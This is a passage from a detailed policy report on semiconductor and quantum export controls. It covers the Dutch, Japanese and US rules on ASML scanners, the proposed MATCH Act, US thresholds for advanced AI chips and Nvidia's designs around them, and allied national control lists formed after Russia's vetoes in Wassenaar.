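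The United States had not listed immersion scanners in 2022, although its rule on factories could apply to them. It listed them in October 2023 with the same lower K, and went further than the Netherlands by including machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometers. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) matched the American limit from 7 September 2024 by adding machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometers. It also lowered a temperature limit in one deposition entry from 45 to 30 degrees Celsius, which brought more tools under control.

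By then the Dutch and American descriptions of the machine were nearly the same, and Japan had listed advanced immersion scanners too. The governments still differed on where the controls applied and what an applicant could expect:

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners listed | Announced October 2023 | In force July 2023 | In force September 2023, extended September 2024 |
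| Destinations that require a license | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | All, with simpler bulk licenses for 42 friendly countries and territories | All outside the EU |
| Policy for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Presumption of denial | Case by case | Case by case |

Dutch ministers say the country's position follows from EU law. The Dutch government described the control as "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and added in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the control "is not an export ban".

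Case-by-case licensing can still end in refusal. The Dutch order allows the minister to withdraw a license for reasons of foreign or security policy. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a license to ship two scanner models to China. The caseload is small enough for individual attention. The ministry expected 24 applications when the 2023 order took effect and 20 a year afterward. The 2024 extension was expected to add nine at first and then five a year. The government does not publish how it decides each case, so outsiders cannot tell how far Dutch practice differs from the American presumption of denial.

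The Netherlands has continued to revise its list. An amendment in the Staatscourant (2025) replaced the technical annex from 1 April 2025, adding some measuring and inspection equipment, and the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) replaced it again that autumn.

### American leverage

The allies had their own reasons to agree. The Dutch government says it shares its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but it also knew that the United States could try to control exports of Dutch machines on its own.

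Countries normally control what leaves their own territory, but the United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under its *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US export law if American parts exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a product with no American parts can fall under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory relied on equipment made with them. In 2020, the United States used an extended version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei, cutting it off from chips that factories in Taiwan were making for it.

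ASML is exposed to such rules because its machines contain American components, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. When the United States listed immersion scanners in October 2023, it required a US license for scanners with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometers if they contained even one American part and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The requirement did not apply if the exporting country had the same machine on its own control list. The Dutch government regained the right to decide on these exports in September 2024, when it extended its list to adopt the control Washington wanted. ASML could then apply for licenses in The Hague instead.

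On 2 December 2024 the United States made this bargain more general. A new foreign direct product rule covered chipmaking equipment made anywhere if it contained even one chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. The rule exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that they had equivalent controls or were expected to adopt them. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

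The exemption gave the two allies a reason to keep their controls close to the American ones. It also let the United States decide what "equivalent" meant, a power that no member has under Wassenaar.

### Who kept selling?

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose while the three governments were negotiating and after their controls took effect. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put Chinese purchases at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. China was the largest market in all three years.

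China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 33 percent in 2025, and the company expected it to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures appear in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, an exchange between a Dutch member of parliament and the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. Nearly half of Tokyo Electron's sales went to China in the spring of 2024.

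Much of the equipment in these figures was for older kinds of chips, which the three governments had chosen not to restrict, and ASML was also delivering Chinese orders that had waited while other customers came first. The figures therefore do not show that the controls failed. But Chinese companies knew months in advance what each ally would restrict. China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, as the Dutch order took effect, and at least some of the Chinese customers were probably buying while they still could.

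In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts argues that US restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The US rules are stronger, but sales figures offer less support for his claim about American companies. Lam Research and Applied Materials each made more than a third of their sales in China in their 2024 financial years.

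### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would replace the open-ended bargaining of the previous four years with a deadline.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give American agencies 60 days to list the most important machines and Chinese facilities, and would require them to start asking allies immediately to control them. After 150 days, the agencies would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or name those that had not. They would have to extend American controls to the machines of each country they named. The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by at most 90 days, if allied governments were taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

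To be exempt from the American rules, an ally would have to control the listed machines for the whole of China, rather than only for particular factories. It would also have to require licenses for anything going to the listed facilities, and refuse them as a matter of policy. If an ally complied and later relaxed its rules, the agencies would have 60 days to reimpose the American ones.

The bill would also extend US law to foreign products with any American content, and to those containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. ASML could not avoid the law by replacing its American parts, because its machines would still need chips.

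The Dutch government's main objection concerns jurisdiction. In answers to parliamentary questions in May and June 2026, Sjoerdsma insisted that each country is responsible for its own export control law. He also cited the EU's regulation, which he reads as requiring country-neutral rules and a separate judgment on every application. Refusing all applications for one country would conflict with that reading. The bill may reduce this conflict, since it would accept "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The Netherlands could keep its neutral wording and refuse every Chinese application, but that would give up the discretion it is trying to defend.

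The proposed US MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all immersion scanners, which the Netherlands restricts only in part, as van Gerven (2026) explains in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. It would also restrict the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Hoogeveen, a member of parliament, asked the minister, Sjoerdsma, whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma did not answer directly and said that the effect would depend on the detailed rules. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the limits would only make Chinese toolmakers develop their own machines faster. This is plausible, but the same argument could be made against the existing controls.

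A company that complies with the American law could also face penalties in China. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign organizations that help carry out another state's extraterritorial rules.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Sjoerdsma traveled to Washington in June to lobby the commerce secretary and members of Congress.

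The bill became more likely to pass in the autumn, when congressional leaders moved to attach it to the annual defense authorization, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that his main priority was now to keep the bill out of the defense authorization, and that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an interest in publicizing the dispute, but the Dutch foreign ministry had used similar language to POLITICO the week before.

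Four days later Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, voiced serious concerns. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" shortly before a technology summit on 2 December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, another Chinese state outlet. He had already promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

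This probably won't be enough. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defense package. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had softened one provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

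The MATCH Act would give a president much less room to trade American controls away in talks with China or to go easier on an ally. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* suggests that the law would make the controls almost immutable, whereas an administration can now change them at will. That overstates the effect, at least for the House bill as introduced, which would expire after five years.

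### Why was it slow without Russia?

Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after it. This was faster than the fourteen months or more that Wassenaar takes for an uncontested change, but not by much, considering that only three governments were involved rather than 42 and they had no formal procedure to follow.

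Much of the delay was about money. The American government had decided to bear the cost of its own controls before it asked anyone else to join, while the Dutch were being asked to restrict their most valuable company for an American policy. The American requests also kept growing. The United States expanded its controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, so an ally that had just matched one version soon faced another. Wassenaar's yearly cycle is slow, but governments that agree to an entry there know which controls they have accepted.

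The three governments also disagreed about China. The United States wanted to keep the machines out of advanced Chinese factories, whoever ran them, while Japan and the Netherlands would list a machine and judge each sale. Negotiators eventually settled the scope of a control by agreeing on a number for overlay, but they could not settle licensing policy that way. The MATCH Act is an attempt to force a resolution of the licensing dispute.

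Outside Wassenaar, American and Japanese controls stay in force whatever the Dutch decide. But ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of the world's immersion scanners, so the Netherlands can still let China buy the machines that the other two governments most want to withhold. The United States responded by claiming jurisdiction over Dutch exports, which it could have done even if Russia had never joined Wassenaar.

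## How is an advanced AI chip defined, and who decides?

American law defines an advanced AI chip by its computing power and its computing power per unit of chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security set both limits and can change them without any other country's approval. Since October 2022, it has announced a major change to its chip controls about every eight months. But it took a year to close the first loophole, and one ambitious rule remained in the regulations for 22 months but was never enforced.

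Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips and has them made in Taiwan. The factories there use American equipment, so under the foreign direct product rule the US definition applies almost everywhere.

### The first test, and how Nvidia designed around it

The US rule of 7 October 2022, which also covered chipmaking equipment, required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

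The second condition was there because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, barely met both conditions. It scored 4,992 and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a legal substitute in China, the A800, with the same computing power but connections cut to 400. It later slowed the connections of the much faster H100 to make the H800, which was also legal to sell in China.

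The slower connections were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024.

Wassenaar's computer entry would not have covered a single A100 either. The entry counts 64-bit operations, and the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion of them per second. Even with the higher weight of 0.9, one chip scores 17.55 weighted teraflops, a quarter of the limit.

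### The 2023 test, worked through

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed and introduced the present test, with effect from 17 November 2023. It starts with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. These operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

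Nvidia's published speed for the A100 is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the result is again 4,992, so a chipmaker gains nothing by moving to shorter numbers. (Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for data in which half the numbers are zero. The formula ignores those.)

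The second measure divides TPP by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.04. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a chipmaker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

A chip is on the list if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of lower-tier chips can use a license exception if they notify the government first.

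The density limit keeps companies from selling a large chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would need a license. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten pieces to get each below 1,600, and the customer would then have to connect all ten to replace one chip.

| Nvidia chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Met the 2022 test? | Meets the 2023 test? |
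|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is just under 3.2, so it stayed out of even the lower tier. This way around the rule cost much more than slowing down a connection, because each H20 uses a full-size die for 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But the H20 kept the fast connections, which the rule no longer counted, and its memory was faster than the H100's. The new formulas also left out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

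The test also covered a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China with a TPP just under 4,800.

The bureau wrote the first test in a hurry, though it consulted its technical advisory committees before October 2022. For the second, it worked with them extensively on the new parameters and received 43 public comments on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and others asked for more consultation before publication and more time to comply. The bureau simplified the formulas but defended its haste, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts; Wassenaar's procedure gives buyers much more than six months.

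### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 close allies and for companies that accepted security conditions. Most other countries would have had caps, with the standard cap set at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

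The rule also controlled AI models directly, through a new entry for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those whose developers had published the weights. A common approximation for the amount of training is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

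where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of the limit. This was the closest that American export law had come to defining an advanced AI model, as opposed to a chip, and it rested on a single number.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested. The 18 exempt countries included only ten of the 27 EU members and left out Poland, which had helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement.

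The bureau published a second rule the day after the Diffusion Rule, and it outlasted the first. A factory may not know how a chip it makes for another company will perform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was controlled unless they had specified grounds to think otherwise. One such ground was that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raised that limit to 35 billion for 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Unlike the Wassenaar computer limit, this limit rises on fixed dates unless someone intervenes.

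### Selling advanced chips to China after all

The government next restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the definition, but left the definition unchanged. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. This instruction to one company brought back connection speed as a criterion, 18 months after the bureau had dropped it. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

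Three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government assured the company that it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that China could also buy the H200 if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January. Officials would review applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualified if it had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States. The rule limited a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of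 what American customers received. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The H200 stayed on the control list throughout because its TPP is more than three times the main limit of 4,800, which the January rule did not change. The rule changed only the government's likely response to a license application, from likely denial to possible approval. An agreed definition therefore constrains governments less than it seems to, because a government can reverse its policy without changing any number in the definition.

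### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore legally use thousands of them in a Malaysian data center.

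The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. It took effect on 19 November, three days after its public release. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case.

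"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer crosses the limit with 758 H100s. Linked data centers count together, so renting 400 chips at each of two connected sites also crosses it. If a data center's use changes after the original sale, whoever holds the chips may need a license, even if they took no part in that sale. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license.

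This is a low limit by the standard of the Diffusion Rule. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, which is typical for training, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s had almost three times the permitted TPP. The new limit therefore covers much more than the training of the largest models, which fits the bureau's stated concern with running advanced models as well as training them.

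The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

Finally, the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. Finished models therefore no longer have their own entry in American export law, and the chip remains the main object that the law defines by numerical thresholds.

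### What is a "super intelligence" semiconductor?

The November rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". According to a footnote, "SI" stands in for "AI" because of an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes that order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, but the government has not defined such systems or the chips that could run them.

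In practice, "SI semiconductor" refers to chips that reach the TPP and density thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control covers the entry for advanced chips, excluding high-bandwidth memory; the entry for computers and components that contain those chips; products from other entries that perform at the same level, such as some encryption equipment; and related software and technology. The definition depends on a chip's performance rather than its use, so it includes a chip bought for weather forecasting if it reaches the thresholds and excludes slower chips regardless of the model they run.

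Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order's definition of SI includes the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition covers ordinary spam filters and the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. The November rule exempts these recommender systems from its remote-access control because they pose less of a threat.

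A legal definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The deadline was 28 November, but no draft appears to have become public by early December. Existing laws and regulations keep the word "AI" in the meantime. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards and state laws. This is harmless for chips, because exporters can ignore the label and check the numerical thresholds. But the parties to an agreement that regulated "superintelligence" without a technical test could interpret the word very differently.

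### Is one government faster than 42?

| Announced | Main change to the US chip controls | Months since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First test, using computing power and connection speed | |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density; more countries | 12 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added | 14 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; presumption for chip factories | 1 |
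| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | 4 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chips for China | 8 |
| November 2026 | Remote access; five more countries; Diffusion Rule rescinded | 10 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the memory controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which also extended American jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment. The table leaves out technical corrections and the instruction on the H20.

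Six changes in 49 months is only somewhat more than Wassenaar's four plenaries in the same period. The first fix took twelve months, as long as the usual gap between plenaries, and Nvidia sold A800s and H800s in China during that time. A single government can also be slow to draft a rule. The Trump administration promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and took eighteen months to produce this one, longer than the fastest Wassenaar changes take to get from a spring meeting into American law.

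The United States is much faster once it has decided to act. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The November rule is an "interim final rule", which let the department skip much of the usual procedure (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment on it for 60 days while it is already in force. No Wassenaar change can bind exporters within days of a decision, and even a few days matter when customers can stockpile chips before a control takes effect.

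### What the speed costs

A rule that one administration can issue alone is easy for the next one to drop. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, and notes that after May 2025 companies could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some parts had written earlier official guidance into law. The reversals on the H20 happened within a single administration. Data centers take years to plan and build, and in the two years to November 2026 their owners had to plan around a worldwide licensing system, then its suspension, and then a control on their customers.

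Lobbying is also easier when there is only one government to persuade. Nvidia took about three months to persuade Washington to let it sell the H20. To remove a control from the Wassenaar lists, it would have had to persuade all 42 members. Washington also faces pressure for tighter controls. When the November rule appeared, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had used for years.

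Events that have little to do with technology can influence when a rule is issued. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had stepped down from Nvidia days earlier. Johnson links Huang's departure to reports about his relationship with an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips. A replacement rule had been due since 2025, so the scandal explains the rule's date better than its contents.

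Who decides is not fixed even within Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November rule and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau has the technical staff and the advisory committees that helped repair the 2022 test. Agencies rarely point out that others wrote their rules.

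Other governments had no vote on any of these definitions, though some influenced them by protesting, as the opponents of the Diffusion Rule did. The EU has since put advanced computing chips on its own list, but partners that copy an American threshold must decide whether to follow each revision. The five countries newly subject to licensing have even less say. None belongs to Wassenaar, so they would not have had a vote there either. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other penalties.

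The current administration shows little interest in sharing the task. According to Wiley Rein, Kratsios argued at the UN Security Council on 23 September against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation. Six days later, the president assigned him to define superintelligence for the United States.

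## How did allies put the blocked items on their own lists?

Allied governments took proposals that had failed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, especially those on quantum technology, and wrote them into their own laws. Spain was first, in May 2023. In September 2024 the United States began requiring licenses to export the items to any country, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. The EU did not add the items to its common list until November 2025. EU law tied that list to what the export control regimes had agreed, so the member states first had to find a legal basis for adding other items.

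### "Wassenaar minus one"

People used the slogan "Wassenaar minus one" for different plans to carry on without Russia. CSIS distinguishes three: expelling Russia, founding a new regime, and leaving the Arrangement unchanged while like-minded members controlled the same items at home and eased trade among themselves.

Expelling Russia was never realistic, since Russia would have had to consent. CSIS found few precedents elsewhere and gives the example of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. Trying to expel Russia could also have alienated other members, such as India and Turkey, which have not joined the Western sanctions against Russia. Wassenaar might then have lost several members, an outcome CSIS calls "minus several".

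Russia could not have vetoed decisions in a new regime, and two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own. But many countries rely on the Wassenaar lists in their domestic law, so abandoning the Arrangement could have undermined controls that still worked. The founders of a new regime would also have had to agree on its purpose and whom to invite. European governments worried that it would openly target China.

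The third plan required much less of everyone because governments can control items at home without anyone's consent, and the Wassenaar experts had already debated the wording. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and other European engineering companies, urged Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, even if Russia vetoed them.

Governments also began carrying out the third plan before they had settled on it. CSIS dates the serious debate to January 2024, when American and European officials discussed the idea in their Trade and Technology Council. By then Spain had controlled exports of quantum computers for about seven months, and Finland had published its own draft controls.

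Officials presented the national lists as fixes for Wassenaar. Japan said it wanted to "supplement" the Arrangement, and Britain said it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system". Norway argued that a control works only if as many countries as possible adopt it. In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry raised the possibility of working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. None of the three belongs to Wassenaar, and this approach would let them take part in the controls without the approval of all 42 members.

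### The American rule of September 2024

On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security put new controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items. To find out what the rule requires, an exporter starts with the item's number on the US control list. Quantum computers are numbered 4A906, where 4 is the computer category and A means equipment. The related software is 4D906 and the technical knowledge is 4E906. A 9 in the third position, followed by a digit from 0 to 7, marks an item that the United States controls in step with partner countries but no regime has adopted.

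Some of the new controls don't carry this mark, because the bureau changed an existing entry where a separate one would have confused exporters. It did this with 3B001, an entry for chipmaking equipment that dates from a multilateral decision.

The new items require a license for export to every destination, including close allies, and they qualify for fewer license exceptions than items on the regimes' lists. Without a further exception, an American company would need a license to sell a listed quantum computer to a university in Tokyo.

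The rule creates that exception, which the bureau named Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It lets exporters ship an item without an individual license to a country whose government has put equivalent controls on the same item. The bureau judges equivalence item by item. If a country controls quantum computers but not the 3D-printing equipment on the American list, exporters can send it the computers under the exception but need a license for the printing equipment. The exception also covers re-exports, so a company in one eligible country can send an American item on to another eligible country.

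Suppose that in late 2024 an American company had orders for a listed quantum computer from two laboratories, one in Britain and one in India. Britain had controlled quantum computers since April, so the company could use the exception and ship. India was not an eligible country, even though it belonged to Wassenaar, so the company had to apply for a license and wait. An order from China would also have required a license application, although officials could treat the two applications very differently.

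The worldwide license requirement applied to allies too, which gave them a reason to adopt the control themselves. Once a government had done so, its companies and laboratories could buy American equipment without waiting for a license. The December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment offered a similar reward by exempting partners.

The rule also restricts the sharing of knowledge. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. For technology used to make gate-all-around transistors, the bureau allowed joint work with certain partners in allied countries to continue if it had begun by 6 September, and let companies keep sharing the technology with foreign staff they already employed. The bureau also issued a general license for quantum technology and asked the public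 what would happen if it withdrew that license.

The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public could comment until 5 November. Until that date, exporters of quantum items did not need licenses for most Wassenaar countries other than Russia.

The rule did not end American efforts in Wassenaar. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to try to add such items to the relevant multilateral list, so American diplomats must keep pursuing controls that Russia has reportedly vetoed.

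### How many items, and how many countries?

Counts of what the exception covers differ because they measure different things. CSIS counts 24 "controlled technologies", but these appear to be list entries rather than separate inventions. A quantum computer, its software and the knowledge needed to build it take up three entries, and the American rule names eleven entries for quantum items alone.

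CSIS counts eleven countries: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. Its timeline of controls adopted in 2024 lists only ten countries besides the United States, including Canada, which is not among the eleven. At least two of the nine European countries are missing from the timeline.

| Country | Date in 2024 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 February | Controlled quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
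| United Kingdom | 11 March | Presented controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items |
| Canada | 19 June | Added quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| Italy | 1 July | Adopted a national list with semiconductor and quantum items |
| Spain | 1 August | Tightened its rules on dual-use technology |
| Australia | 14 August | Updated its Defence and Strategic Goods List |
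| United States | 6 September | Introduced the worldwide requirement and the exception |
| Netherlands | 7 September | Extended its controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Japan | 8 September | Expanded controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes |
| Finland | 15 September | Brought a new export control act into force |
| Norway | 3 October | Introduced controls on "critical goods and technologies" |

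A country can qualify for the exception for some items and not others, so the number of eligible countries depends on the item. That number also changes when another government adopts a control and the bureau recognizes it.

The table comes from CSIS's count in late 2024, and its dates mark different stages of lawmaking. The British date, for example, is when ministers put the UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) before Parliament. The regulations took effect on 1 April.

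Six of these countries acted earlier in 2024 than the United States, and Spain had listed quantum computers more than fifteen months before the United States acted. The American, Dutch and Japanese measures then followed on three consecutive days, which is hard to explain without coordination. The bureau wrote that its controls came out of extensive discussions with international partners and were consistent with what several of them had already adopted.

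Several allies imposed controls on quantum computers before the United States did, although it had acted first on chipmaking equipment. These allies presumably went first because they had little trade to lose and had already accepted the idea of controlling quantum computers in Wassenaar.

### Why a Russian veto also froze the EU's list

Canada or Australia can add an item to its control list when it chooses, but EU countries share a common list, Annex I of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. In *Leifer* and *Werner*, two judgments of October 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that restrictions on dual-use exports belong to the common commercial policy, the trade policy the EU conducts for all its members.

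The European Commission can change Annex I by a delegated act, which is a regulation it adopts on its own. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within two months. But under Article 17(1), changes to the list must follow commitments that the member states have accepted "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements", or under treaties.

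Until 2025 the Commission used this power to copy the regimes' decisions. When Russia vetoed an entry in Vienna, there was no decision to copy, and the Commission acknowledged in its January 2024 white paper that this blocked updates to the EU's own list. The regulation has a separate provision for EU controls that do not come from a regime, but it covers only cyber-surveillance technology, and nobody had yet used it.

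The EU countries that wanted quantum controls therefore had to begin with national ones. Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to control items outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The government notifies the Commission, which publishes all such lists in a compilation. Article 10 allows any other member state to require its exporters to get licenses for the items in the compilation.

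Spain used Article 9 in May 2023 to control quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies, and the Netherlands did the same for its chipmaking equipment in June. Lithuania's list, also from June, instead aimed to weaken Russia's ability to wage war by banning exports of goods such as aircraft engines, machinery and measuring devices. The Commission's first compilation, published on 20 October 2023, included two of these three lists. France and Italy added theirs in 2024.

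### What was wrong with national lists?

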